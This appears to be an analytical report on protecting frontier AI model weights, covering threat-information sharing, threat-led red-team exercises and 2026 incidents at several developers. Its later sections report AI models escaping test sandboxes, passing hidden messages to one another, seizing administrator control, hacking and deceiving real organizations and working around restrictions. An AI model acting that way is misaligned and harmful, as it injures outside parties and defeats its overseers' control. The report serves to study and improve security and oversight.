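An attempt to steal weights clearly belongs in the category of threats. The agreement also allows recipients to use the information only for safety and security, for example to find weaknesses in their own systems, improve their monitoring or prepare for incidents. This limit should reassure a company that fears giving commercial secrets to a rival.

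It's hard to tell how well the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement works. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* says that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) reports that sharing has led to concrete improvements at member firms. Neither gives counts or describes a shared report about attempted weight theft. Outsiders can't check the agreement's terms either, because the full text isn't public, as a comment on an online discussion site, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out.

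Jailbreaks are probably easier to share than intrusions. Each developer knows that its own models can be jailbroken, and a jailbreak for one model often works on others. Telling a rival about a jailbreak is only mildly embarrassing, much less so than admitting that an intruder spent a month in the company's internal network.

The forum plans to try sharing information with frontier developers other than its six members. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, its director, Meserole (2026), urged Congress to strengthen existing channels instead of building new ones. He also asked for clearer guidance on what companies can share under antitrust and export control law. He made that request more than a year after the members signed their agreement, so the agreement has evidently not settled every legal question.

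#### How highly experts rate sharing

Information and incident sharing came second in importance but sixth in cost-effectiveness in the expert rankings by Gekker and colleagues. The researchers collected ideas in interviews, then held a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society scored them. Seven other experts judged how difficult each idea would be. The importance ranking uses the average scores, while the cost-effectiveness ranking also takes account of the effort required and how much other people are already doing.

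With so few participants, one or two people could have changed the order of closely ranked ideas. Irregular, a red-teaming company that employs some of the authors, helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for overseeing AI agents. The paper lists several recommendations that could bring these companies business, including red-teaming standards and audits, but information sharing isn't one of them. That makes its ranking somewhat more trustworthy than the high one for red-teaming specifications. But the studies of existing feeds are a reason to expect less from sharing that consists mainly of indicators.

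### What a few rivals could tell each other

A small group of competitors can form a sharing body. McCann (2026), in *US Comms Giants Unite for New Cyber Initiative*, reports that eight large US communications companies, including AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile, have started their own ISAC, with their chief information security officers as its first board. Having the people who run security in charge should help with trust. The precedent is less hopeful for AI developers because AT&T and Verizon had already found Chinese state hackers in their networks in 2024, whereas AI developers would need to cooperate this closely before a comparable loss.

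Anonymity works poorly in a group this small. In an ISAC with thousands of banks, removing the victim's name hides it quite well. If one of six developers submits an anonymous report, each of the others has only five candidates, and if the report mentions a particular cloud company or type of chip, there may be only one. Members would have to either trust each other enough to report under their own names or give the details to a neutral analyst who passes on only the lesson.

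The potential benefit is large, though. Suppose an intelligence service uses the same method against all six developers, and each has a 20 percent chance of noticing in time to warn the others. If those chances are independent and developers always share what they notice, each developer's chance of finding out about the attack rises from 20 percent to 74 percent. If a developer that notices tells the others only half the time, the chance is still 53 percent. But if all six rely on the same monitoring product, they may all miss the attack, in which case sharing adds nothing.

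What members gain also depends on what they share. A careful spy would use different servers against each developer, so a list of addresses from one would not match anything in the others' logs. A description of the spy's method might still help. For example, if one developer reported that the intruder got in through an outside evaluator's account and copied files in small pieces to stay under an alarm threshold, the others could check for both that day.

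Some other information seems both useful and fairly safe to share:

- **Compromised suppliers.** A developer can warn others about a cloud provider or contractor without revealing much about its own defenses.
- **Experience with controls.** If a limit on outgoing data produced 400 false alarms in its first week, the next developer to install one would like to know how to avoid them.
- **Counts of intrusions.** A neutral analyst could add up how many intruders got in and how many could have read the weights. Six developers could then estimate their risk from real figures instead of invented ones.

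Developers will be more reluctant to describe weaknesses they haven't fixed or employees they suspect of spying, with good reason. A shared archive of weaknesses would itself be worth stealing, and an intruder already reading one member's email would see a warning sent to all six and learn that someone had noticed. Members would need to send the most sensitive reports to a few named people, over systems separate from their normal networks.

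#### Classified intelligence

Even if all six developers told each other everything, they could share only what they had noticed. An intelligence agency might detect a theft that the victim had missed, for example by finding stolen weights on a foreign government's computers. Sharing among companies cannot provide this independent check on their own records.

Gekker and colleagues' proposal for public-private partnerships, which ranked sixth in importance, includes sharing classified threat intelligence with developers. Meserole notes that many developers already have voluntary channels with the US government. To use classified information, however, a developer needs staff with security clearances and a secure place for them to read it. Those staff must also be able to act on it without telling colleagues why. An instruction to replace every password at one supplier by Friday is useful even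 if the engineers never learn the reason, whereas a general warning that a hostile state is interested in AI adds nothing to what they already know.

Agencies also have reasons to withhold warnings. If a developer suddenly closes the exact route a foreign service is using, that service may work out how the agency learned of it, and the agency could lose its source. Officials may decide that protecting the source matters more than warning the developer, particularly if the weights have already been stolen. A developer that receives no warning therefore can't tell whether the agency has seen no theft or is protecting its source.

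## What can a red team reveal about the risk of weight theft?

A developer can hire a red team to attack its systems. Unlike an intelligence agency, the team will go over the attack with the developer afterward. If the team reaches the weights, the developer knows that someone could have stolen them. The developer learns less if the team fails, because the team may be much less capable than the attacker it is imitating.

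Most penetration tests aren't designed to assess the risk of weight theft. A tester might spend a week looking for flaws in one website and then report a list of them. In a *threat-led* exercise, the planners start from a particular attacker and its goal, and the testers may try any route that attacker would use, including through the company's staff and suppliers.

### How an exercise runs

Financial regulators have the most experience with threat-led tests. The Bank of England started its program, CBEST, in 2014, and the European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Since January 2025, EU law has required the financial firms that regulators select to go through such a test at least every three years. Applied to model weights, an exercise would go roughly like this:

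1. A handful of people at the developer, the control group, approve the exercise. They don't tell the staff who watch for intruders, who would otherwise be more alert than usual.
2. A threat intelligence firm works out who would want the weights and how those groups usually operate, and writes scenarios. One might involve an intelligence service that starts with a supplier, and another an employee who takes a bribe.
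3. The control group and the testers agree on the target and the rules, including which systems the testers mustn't disrupt and who can stop the exercise.
4. The testers attack. TIBER-EU allows at least 12 weeks for this.
5. Both sides compare records. For each thing the testers did, the defenders check whether a system logged it, whether an alarm went off and whether anyone responded. The two teams then replay parts of the attack together.
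6. The developer repairs what failed, and the testers try the same thing again.

The red team should try to steal a decoy, such as a file of random numbers with the same size and protection as the real weights. If the testers copied the real weights to their own machines, attackers could steal them from there too.

A real spy can wait a year for someone to make a mistake, but few clients would pay testers to wait that long. So when the testers get stuck, the control group can give them a "leg-up", such as a working employee password, which lets them test the inner defenses even if the outer ones hold. The testers then have to state in their report what help they had, because reaching the weights with a password they were given is a different finding from reaching them unaided.

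The last step, retesting the repairs, is the easiest to skip. British and European regulators expect a firm to agree on a repair plan, but its next full exercise may be years away. A developer that wants to know whether a repair works has to arrange the retest itself.

### What testers keep finding

The Bank of England publishes thematic reports on the weaknesses that CBEST testers find across banks and other financial firms. European authorities publish less about the results of their tests. In the United States, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA describes some of its own red-team exercises in detail without naming the organizations. The same few problems turn up in both countries:

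| Weakness | What testers found | A possible equivalent at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Weak or badly stored passwords, and accounts with too much access. Valid accounts were behind 54 percent of successful attempts in 121 US government assessments in fiscal 2022 | An engineer's account that can read weights the engineer never uses |
| Separation | Paths from office computers to important systems | A laptop with a route to the training cluster |
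| Monitoring | Missing logs, or alarms that nobody acted on | A slow copy of a very large file that sets off no alarm |
| Upkeep | Servers with known flaws or factory settings | An old test server still connected to weight storage |
| People | Staff who opened bait emails, and help desks that gave away access | A contractor's help desk that resets passwords over the phone |

A red team can break in using well-known techniques. In 2022, CISA's testers got into a large critical infrastructure organization with phishing emails and moved between several of its sites. The organization had a mature security program but never detected them, even when they tried to provoke a response. Multi-factor authentication kept them out of one sensitive system, and they ran out of time on another.

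In early 2023, another CISA team entered a federal agency through a server with a known flaw and went unnoticed for about five months. In a third exercise, which CISA reported in November 2024, the testers got in through a back door that another company's testers had left after an earlier security check.

A developer can't use these cases to estimate how often a typical company would fail. CISA generally tests organizations that ask for it, and it probably publishes the more instructive results. Frontier developers also employ better security engineers than most of these organizations can. But the operator in the 2022 exercise had good security by ordinary standards, and its defenders still missed everything.

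Each of the Bank of England's reports lists much the same faults. The mix of firms changes from year to year, so the reports would look alike even if every tested firm repaired every fault. Their similarity therefore doesn't show that firms leave faults unrepaired.

The direct evidence on whether organizations fix the weaknesses testers find is patchy and fairly discouraging. Cobalt, which sells penetration tests, reported in 2025 that its customers had resolved 48 percent of findings and 69 percent of the serious ones. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2018 that one weapons program had corrected only 1 of the 20 weaknesses from its previous assessment. Program officials said they had worked out a solution and blamed a contractor for the failure to implement it. After CISA's testers told the federal agency about the flaw they had entered through, the agency took more than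 two weeks to patch the server.

### What a failed attack proves

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 developers each hire a red team, and that a certain attacker could steal the weights of 50 of them. If the red teams succeed 60 percent of the time when theft is possible and never when it isn't, they will succeed against 30 of the vulnerable developers and fail against the other 20 and all 50 secure ones. A developer whose red team fails is therefore one of 70, of which 20 are vulnerable, so its chance of being vulnerable falls from 50 percent to about 29 percent. A second, independent failure lowers it to about 14 percent.

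Suppose an intelligence service could steal the weights of 50 out of 100 developers, and a red team imitating it would succeed against only 20 percent of those 50. The team would fail against the other 40, as well as against the 50 developers the service couldn't breach. A developer that passes one such test would therefore still have about a 44 percent chance (40 in 90) of being vulnerable to the service, down from 50 percent before the test.

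| Failed attacks in a row | Team that would succeed 60% of the time | Team that would succeed 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 29% | 44% |
| 2 | 14% | 39% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 29% |

About four failures by the weaker team provide as much reassurance as one by the stronger team. The table also assumes that the attacks are independent. If the second team has the same training and tries the same routes, it will tend to miss what the first one missed. For example, if it has only a 20 percent chance of breaching a vulnerable developer that the first team failed to breach, two failures leave the risk at 24 percent instead of 14.

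A starting estimate of 50 percent may be too low for state attackers. A developer that starts out 90 percent sure that a top intelligence service could steal its weights should still be 78 percent sure if the better team fails, or 88 percent sure if the weaker one does. That developer shouldn't need a red team to know it has a problem, though a red team might still show it where to start fixing it.

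A developer could roughly estimate a red team's success rate by planting weaknesses for the team to find. If the control group secretly plants ten and the testers find six, 60 percent is a reasonable first guess. That guess could be far off if the planted weaknesses are easier to find than real ones, or if a real theft needs several weaknesses in a row.

Old results also lose value as a developer adds servers, suppliers and staff. If a year of changes has a 20 percent chance of opening a new route to the weights, a developer that had cut its risk to 14 percent is back at 31 percent a year later, slightly higher than after its first test.

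Leg-ups let an organization learn about one step of a theft at a time. In the earlier worked example, an intruder who could read the weights had a one in five chance of getting them out, an estimate based on three such intruders who had left without them. If red-team members start from inside ten times and never get the decoy out, adding those ten failures to the three lowers the chance to one in 15 by the same rule of thumb. The estimated rate of theft then falls from about 0.03 a year to about 0.01. But a team that makes ten attempts in one month has mostly the same blind spots each time, so the ten may deserve to count as only one or two.

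A success is much easier to interpret than a failure, and it also indicates what an attack would cost. If five people reach the decoy in 12 weeks for $500,000, without help from the organization being tested, an attacker with similar skills could probably do it for about the same amount, which is far less than the cost of training a frontier model.

### What is known about OpenAI and Anthropic

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies are at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same placement,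 while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they are "not even fully" at SL3.

Whether a developer is at SL3 or just below it matters if the attacker is a criminal group, which SL3 should stop. It matters much less if the attacker is an intelligence service, which even a developer that fully meets SL3 shouldn't expect to stop.

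Faisal reports Anthropic's objection that RAND carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a reasonable objection to a precise rating, because an outside assessor has to rely on public documents, interviews and knowledge of similar companies. They could overlook a defense that the company keeps secret, or give it credit for a rule that its staff ignore. An assessor with access could examine the settings and ask for records, but would still be judging how an attack would go. Only a live test would show whether the defenders notice someone copying a large file at night.

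The objection is weaker for state attackers, because Anthropic itself has conceded the point. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has an appendix on weight security, which ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarizes. Anthropic's current protections, which it calls ASL-3, are meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain together previously unknown flaws. Anthropic writes that no frontier developer, itself included, can stop these attackers.

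ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 are separate standards, but they cover roughly the same attackers. RAND's level also includes insiders, so a company that leaves the more sophisticated insiders out of scope might well end up "just below" it. RAND's outside assessment and Anthropic's own account are therefore closer than the dispute suggests. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to look secure, so its admission is more believable than its reassurances. It seems to agree about how secure the industry should be, since its scaling policy names RAND's SL4 in its recommendations for all developers, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

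Anthropic expects weight theft to become harder to prevent, and ai.rud.is lists its reasons. They include new computing sites at providers with uneven security, and attackers whose abilities are improving faster than defenses. Anthropic also expects stealing the weights to become more attractive as it makes its models harder to distill or to use without safeguards. All of these are reasons not to rely on an old red-team result.

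The appendix names ten controls, among them limits on outgoing data, a rule that two people must approve access to weights, and hourly logins for the most powerful cloud accounts. A red team could usefully test these, for example by finding out whether the second person checks a request before approving it, and how slowly someone would have to copy a file to stay under the data limit. The public can't tell how the controls have performed, because Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six.

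In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request an outside review of these reports. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust didn't use this power for the August report, and thinks it should next time. An outside review would be useful, but it would be another assessment, not a live test.

OpenAI said in March 2025 that it had hired SpecterOps, a security company, to run simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. Neither company appears to have published the results of a live red-team attempt to steal its weights, so outsiders can't know whether any such results were good or bad.

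#### Other kinds of red team

When an AI developer reports that it has improved its red-teaming, the improvement may have nothing to do with theft. Anthropic's public safety roadmap included a goal called "World-class internal red-teaming", which the company declared complete in October 2026. It had built an automated system that looks for ways around the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. The system beat the best human submissions to Anthropic's bug bounties in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

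That doesn't show how well Anthropic protects its weights, which it aims to secure better through a broad hardening effort by July 2027. But if similar automation works against computer networks, a developer could repeat parts of a test after every major change instead of once every few years. Attackers could use the same kind of automation, so it might raise the real danger as well as the testers' success rate.

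An exercise closer to weight security involved METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. One of its staff spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking the system Anthropic uses to check whether its AI agents are misbehaving. The tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them, ai.rud.is reports. None was as severe as the ones Anthropic already knew about, according to thezvi. That could mean Anthropic understands its system well. It also means the worst known weaknesses hadn't been fixed, and more testing wouldn't have fixed them.

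### Who can imitate an intelligence service?

RAND's 2024 report recommended that developers hire outside red teams that can realistically simulate the attackers they face. A developer can truthfully say it "passed a red-team test" after anything from a two-day scan to a three-month campaign. A specification for these tests could set how much time, money and starting access the testers should have for each type of attacker, so that different developers' results would be roughly comparable. It could also require the testers to report what help they received during the test and how many defenders knew about it.

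Gekker and colleagues describe the goal as "adversary-calibrated" testing of both AI systems and the infrastructure supporting them. Their experts rated the specification highly for cost-effectiveness, but it didn't make the top ten for importance. This seems sensible, because writing a specification costs little compared with most security work but won't improve security until developers act on the results. Protocols for auditing AI companies came seventh in importance.

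Both recommendations could bring business to Irregular, where some of the authors work. RAND gave the peer reviewers the full disclosure and specifically asked them whether the method could favor such interests. That review helps, but a standard can still describe the service its authors already offer. A developer that wants a favorable result can also hire an undemanding team. European rules limit this for banks by requiring an outside threat intelligence firm for every test and outside testers for at least every third test.

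Some people would rather have a government do the testing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that protecting weights from states would take constant penetration testing by the US National Security Agency or a similar body. In the example, such a team might succeed 60 percent of the time where a private team would succeed 20 percent, so each failed attack would be far more informative.

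But an intelligence agency may not be willing to use its best methods, because the developer's systems would record them and anyone who later broke into those systems could read the records. If the agency used only the methods it was willing to reveal, its success rate might not be much better than a good private team's. The developer would also have to show its weak points to a government that might one day want access to the weights. A possible compromise is for private testers with security clearances to do the work, while the agency chooses the scenarios and tells the testers whether their methods resemble those of real spies.

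### Does a finding move a budget?

Managers have dismissed red-team findings often enough to suggest that a finding usually motivates them less than a breach does. A breach costs money and usually angers customers, while an exercise only produces a report. There seems to be no good study comparing how much companies spend after each, however, and the British survey of breached firms found that even real breaches often change little.

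In the exercise that CISA published in November 2024, the organization's own security team had previously identified a vulnerability that mattered in the attack. Its leaders had given the vulnerability a low priority because they misjudged how likely someone was to exploit it and how much damage that could do. Officials in the weapons programs that the Government Accountability Office studied dismissed some test results as unrealistic. They were probably right in some cases, since testers do get help that real attackers don't. But the objection is easy to make about any test, and making it wrongly has no consequences until a real attacker succeeds.

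Banks have less freedom to ignore a red team's findings. A firm tested under CBEST has to agree on a repair plan with supervisors, who can keep asking about it, so a finding has consequences even though nobody has lost any money. Frontier developers have no equivalent for weight security. Faisal reports that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies' spending on security doesn't match what they say about the risk, and that they should have to do more.

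A developer could create some of this pressure itself by deciding before the exercise what it will do in response to each result. For example, the board might agree that if the testers reach the decoy without help, the company will pay for a stated set of controls within 90 days and keep its next model off the affected systems until testers fail to reach the decoy in a retest. Managers would then have to argue about whether the test is realistic before they know the result. The security team would learn more from even a modest commitment like this than from a general promise to take the findings seriously.

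### Sharing what a test finds

A red-team report could help an attacker break into the company that paid for it. In December 2020, the security company FireEye disclosed that a state-sponsored attacker had stolen the tools its red teams used on customers. FireEye responded by publishing hundreds of ways to detect or block the tools. If the attacker had stolen descriptions of customers' unrepaired weaknesses, the theft would have been harder to deal with, because FireEye couldn't have fixed those weaknesses by publishing anything.

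According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic left specific weaknesses in its monitoring of AI agents out of the public report to keep them out of search results and the data that future models learn from. The possible attackers here include Anthropic's own AI.

The Bank of England reduces the risk of exposing any one firm's weaknesses by collecting results from many firms and publishing only what they have in common. With only six AI developers, a published common weakness would still help an attacker, who would have few targets to try. It could work better for a neutral analyst to send the other developers a check to run privately, without saying who had failed it. For example, the analyst could ask them to test whether their help desk will reset a password for someone using a contractor's name. This request reveals little about the company where the attack worked, and the others could run the test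 that afternoon.

Testing firms could share lessons between developers most easily, because a firm that works for several developers already knows which weaknesses they share. Its contracts will usually forbid it to tell one client about another, but developers could agree to let it reuse the general lesson once the first client has repaired the weakness. Waiting for the repair protects the first client but leaves the others exposed for longer. If repairs take a year, an intelligence service may well find the same weakness before the other clients are warned.

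Weaknesses at shared suppliers should be reported immediately. If testers reach one developer's weights through a cloud company that also serves the other five, the cloud company needs to know, and the other developers need at least an instruction to restrict that connection.

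## What have AI developers learned from one another's incidents?

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its own models had broken into another company during a test. Anthropic then searched its records for similar incidents and found three within two days. The intruders were the developers' own models, and nobody is known to have stolen model weights, but these incidents are the best public evidence so far of how frontier developers respond when something goes wrong at a rival. Developers seem able to check quickly for a problem they have just read about, but there is much less evidence that a rival's trouble leads them to make expensive changes.

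### From OpenAI's test to Anthropic's records

Before releasing a model, developers test how good it is at hacking to learn what safeguards it needs. They usually run the tests in a *sandbox*, a computing environment that is supposed to be sealed off from other systems. They turn off some of the safeguards that customers get, because these would hide what the model can do. In a common test, the model has to find information hidden in the systems of an invented company.

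OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that its models had escaped a sandbox and broken into the hosting site Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face had detected the breach and announced it five days earlier, before anyone knew whose AI was responsible.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), this disclosure prompted the company to start a review on July 23. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and examined 141,006 runs (single attempts at a test) in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest of them from April. In each one, Claude got online from a test environment belonging to the red-teaming company Irregular and broke into a real organization's systems. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations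 before publishing its findings on July 30, and neither had noticed the break-in.

The three incidents occurred in six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Before July, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after testing. A random sample of one run in ten would have had slightly less than an even chance of including at least one of the six, and about a one in 300 chance of including all three incidents. OpenAI's disclosure was more useful than a general reminder to be careful because it gave Anthropic a reason to search every run for one specific problem.

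Anthropic calls its review proactive, and it did act before any victim complained. But Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that compared the two cases, points out that each developer already had the records of its own incident and examined them only after something else drew its attention.

### The warnings OpenAI already had

OpenAI also had warnings from its own systems, as it described in a technical report in late August. In May, an internal team saw models leaving messages for one another in a shared software store and getting onto the internet when they weren't supposed to. On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it.

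On July 5, after the store crashed, OpenAI's responders found that models had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, blocked the routes they knew about and let the tests resume on July 7. The models were back on the internet the next day and broke into Hugging Face that weekend. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signs could have led it to respond sooner. The leaders in charge of incident response hadn't realized how significant the messages between models were.

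OpenAI therefore had three chances in six weeks to learn from its own near misses, and each time it did nothing or made a narrow repair. Anthropic stopped all its tests two days after reading about a competitor's incident. But the events weren't equally serious. By July 21, the models had harmed a real company, and this was widely known. The different responses thus don't show that companies learn more from others' failures than from their own near misses. A fairer test would be whether Anthropic would have searched its records after hearing about OpenAI's problems in May, but no public account of them was available then.

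### One evaluator, four developers

On July 27, Anthropic shared its findings with Irregular, which also tested models for Anthropic's competitors. In its August 4 post on third-party testing, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that Irregular had contacted it on July 29 about a similar incident involving OpenAI's models. OpenAI learned of this incident because its own announcement, eight days earlier, had led Anthropic to search its records, and Anthropic's search had led Irregular to investigate.

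Mann then reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that a Meta model had broken into a company during a test by Irregular and changed that company's internal systems. Meta confirmed the break-in on August 5, and a spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Google confirmed three such incidents on September 18, after The Wall Street Journal reported them.

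| Whose models, and whose test | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, its own test (Hugging Face) | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 21 |
| Anthropic, Irregular's test | From April | July 24 | July 30 |
| OpenAI, Irregular's test | Not clear | July 29 | August 4 |
| Meta, Irregular's test | Not clear | Late July | August 5 |
| Google, Irregular's test | May | Late July | September 18 |

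Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each attacked a real company that happened to have the same name as an invented one. These incidents at Irregular were so similar because the developers unknowingly shared a weakness. Irregular's spokesperson said the same security issues lay behind the Google incident and the others (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

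People involved disagree about why the tests had internet access. Irregular told The Wall Street Journal that Google's model wasn't supposed to have it. But Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reports, citing a source, that the access was meant to make the tests realistic, and that Irregular and the developers hadn't fully agreed on procedures. Either way, each side could assume that the other had checked the connection, and the same misunderstanding could then recur with every client.

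Before July 24, four developers each seemed to have a clean record at Irregular. As in the earlier example of a shared cloud company, those four records provided little more evidence than one would have, and one discovery led every other client to check. Unlike in that example, someone other than the developers suffered the loss.

However, Robinson (2026) warns against treating the summer's incidents as one failure repeated several times. Irregular was not involved in the Hugging Face breach, or when Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, downloaded the answers to a test from a website that its sandbox allowed it to visit.

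### A test that began four days after the warning

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, made a different mistake. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations, including attempts to deceive them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

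AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on July 28 and contained the incident within about an hour. But the exercise had begun on July 25, four days after OpenAI's disclosure and two days after Anthropic stopped its own tests. It isn't clear whether anyone had warned AISI about what Anthropic was finding.

AISI acknowledges that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and didn't revisit that decision quickly enough. OpenAI's announcement might have prompted it to, but AISI could easily have thought the news didn't apply, because OpenAI's models had escaped from a sealed environment and AISI had left its own open on purpose. Four days is also very little time for a public body to change how it tests. Even so, anyone who had asked what the models might do once online would have had reason to delay the exercise.

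### Who published a review

Anthropic urged other developers to review their own records, but few have published anything comparable. OpenAI's technical report is the most detailed. OpenAI also gave two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, information to assess how its models had behaved. AISI published a technical report and began auditing its past tests for similar behavior.

Meta confirmed its incident but had not released a full report by August 10, according to Robinson. Google has confirmed the main facts but hasn't published a review. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google felt the May incidents did not require public disclosure, and TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) notes that Google hasn't named the victims or the model. xAI, SpaceX's AI division, doesn't seem to have published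 a review. It may have done one privately and found nothing, or it may not have done one.

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, points out that Google was the last of the four to go public. The delay probably did little to prolong other developers' exposure to this weakness, since Irregular had told its affected clients in July and says it fixed the problem weeks before Google's disclosure. But because of the delay, the public record in August showed only three of the four affected developers.

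Google also had information that could have helped others understand the models. Google says Gemini stopped each time it realized it had reached a real company. Of the three Claude models in Anthropic's incidents, the oldest kept going after recognizing that its target was real, the second persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, and only the newest stopped. Anthropic cautions against drawing conclusions from three cases, so details of three more from Google would have been useful.

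### What the developers changed

Some of the changes clearly came from other organizations' incidents. Claude hadn't needed to escape, because the connection was already open. Yet Anthropic writes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) that it learned from OpenAI's disclosure that it should strengthen the sandbox itself. It moved its high-risk cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation and had its own unreleased models look for ways out.

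Anthropic also built simulations based partly on the incidents at OpenAI and AISI. It used them to test a model it had deliberately trained on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating. The model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outsiders. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. Such simulations are close to what March and colleagues meant by simulating experience, and Anthropic could build them only because OpenAI and AISI had published enough detail.

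The comparison also helped developers find a cause that might not have been obvious from one incident. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test, or 22 percent, but those made up 93 percent of the tasks that models discussed in the messages they left for one another. At AISI, mistakes in some of the instructions had led a model to believe that it couldn't succeed without going out of bounds. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that every task has a solution, and it has added a deliberately broken, unsolvable exercise to its pre-release checks, which had not revealed the behavior seen in the incidents. The earlier airline study found that companies learned more from errors with a mix of causes, and this looks like an example.

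Other repairs were more straightforward:

- **Watching tests as they run.** A security researcher told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, that the apparent lack of real-time monitoring was concerning. Anthropic has since built a system that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person.
- **Deciding when to stop.** At OpenAI, staff who receive a serious alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach.
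- **Giving clear limits.** Anthropic wants testers to tell a model that it *should not* use the internet, instead of telling it that it has no internet access, which might turn out to be false.
- **Justifying internet access.** AISI will treat a live connection as something its staff must argue for in each case, and is adding finer controls on what models can reach.

#### What changed for weights

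The July incidents led to at least one emergency involving weights. By July 23, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work with the family of models behind the Hugging Face breach had stopped and that they had locked down the weights. Six days later, on July 29, they found another saved version from the same family still in use, even though the crisis had the whole company's attention. OpenAI later moved the saved versions to restricted storage and began changing their encryption keys. A developer investigating a theft would risk overlooking weights in the same way if it couldn't quickly list every copy it had.

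Anthropic has described larger improvements in weight security, but most of them came before the July incidents. In early April, it began cutting the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights. It also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents the reassignment as one of the changes made after the July incidents, but Anthropic says most teams had finished by early summer.

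Anthropic gives a different reason for the April effort. It had built a model capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and it thought its exposure was growing faster than its defenses. It is encouraging that a developer can make costly changes without waiting for anyone's breach, but this also means the changes aren't evidence of learning from a peer. Anthropic's foresight was also incomplete, since it admits that the effort overlooked its evaluations, especially those run by outside companies.

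### The autumn incidents

Two later disclosures suggest how far the lessons reached. On October 9, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

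In one of these cases, Fortune reported, a Claude model had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The case suggests that Anthropic's July search was too narrow. It doesn't show that the repairs Anthropic made in August failed, because it happened in July. Prompted by OpenAI's incident, Anthropic had looked at cybersecurity tests in which a model might have been online when it shouldn't have been. Such a search could easily miss a model that misbehaved in another kind of test or in everyday work inside the company. Anthropic's new rules were also narrow at first. In August, it blocked internet access by default in cybersecurity tests, and it extended the restriction to its other internal evaluations only after it had found problems there too.

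OpenAI had a second incident. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November, reports that a research model gained limited internet access and that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. This happened within about a month of a technical report that promised tighter limits on outgoing connections. OpenAI had evidently not yet learned to keep its models off the internet reliably.

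In June, OpenAI staff had let a suspicious test continue, but in September the company stopped its most important work for 11 days. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The company seems to have learned how to respond to the problem sooner than it learned how to prevent it. By then it was mostly learning from its own experience, so the pause is weak evidence of how it would have reacted to reading about another company's incident.

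### Incidents closer to weight theft

The record of outsiders and employees taking things from AI developers is longer but thinner:

| Case | What someone obtained | When other developers could have heard |
|---|---|---|
| Google engineer, 2022–23 | Files on chips and data-center software | March 2024, from the criminal charges |
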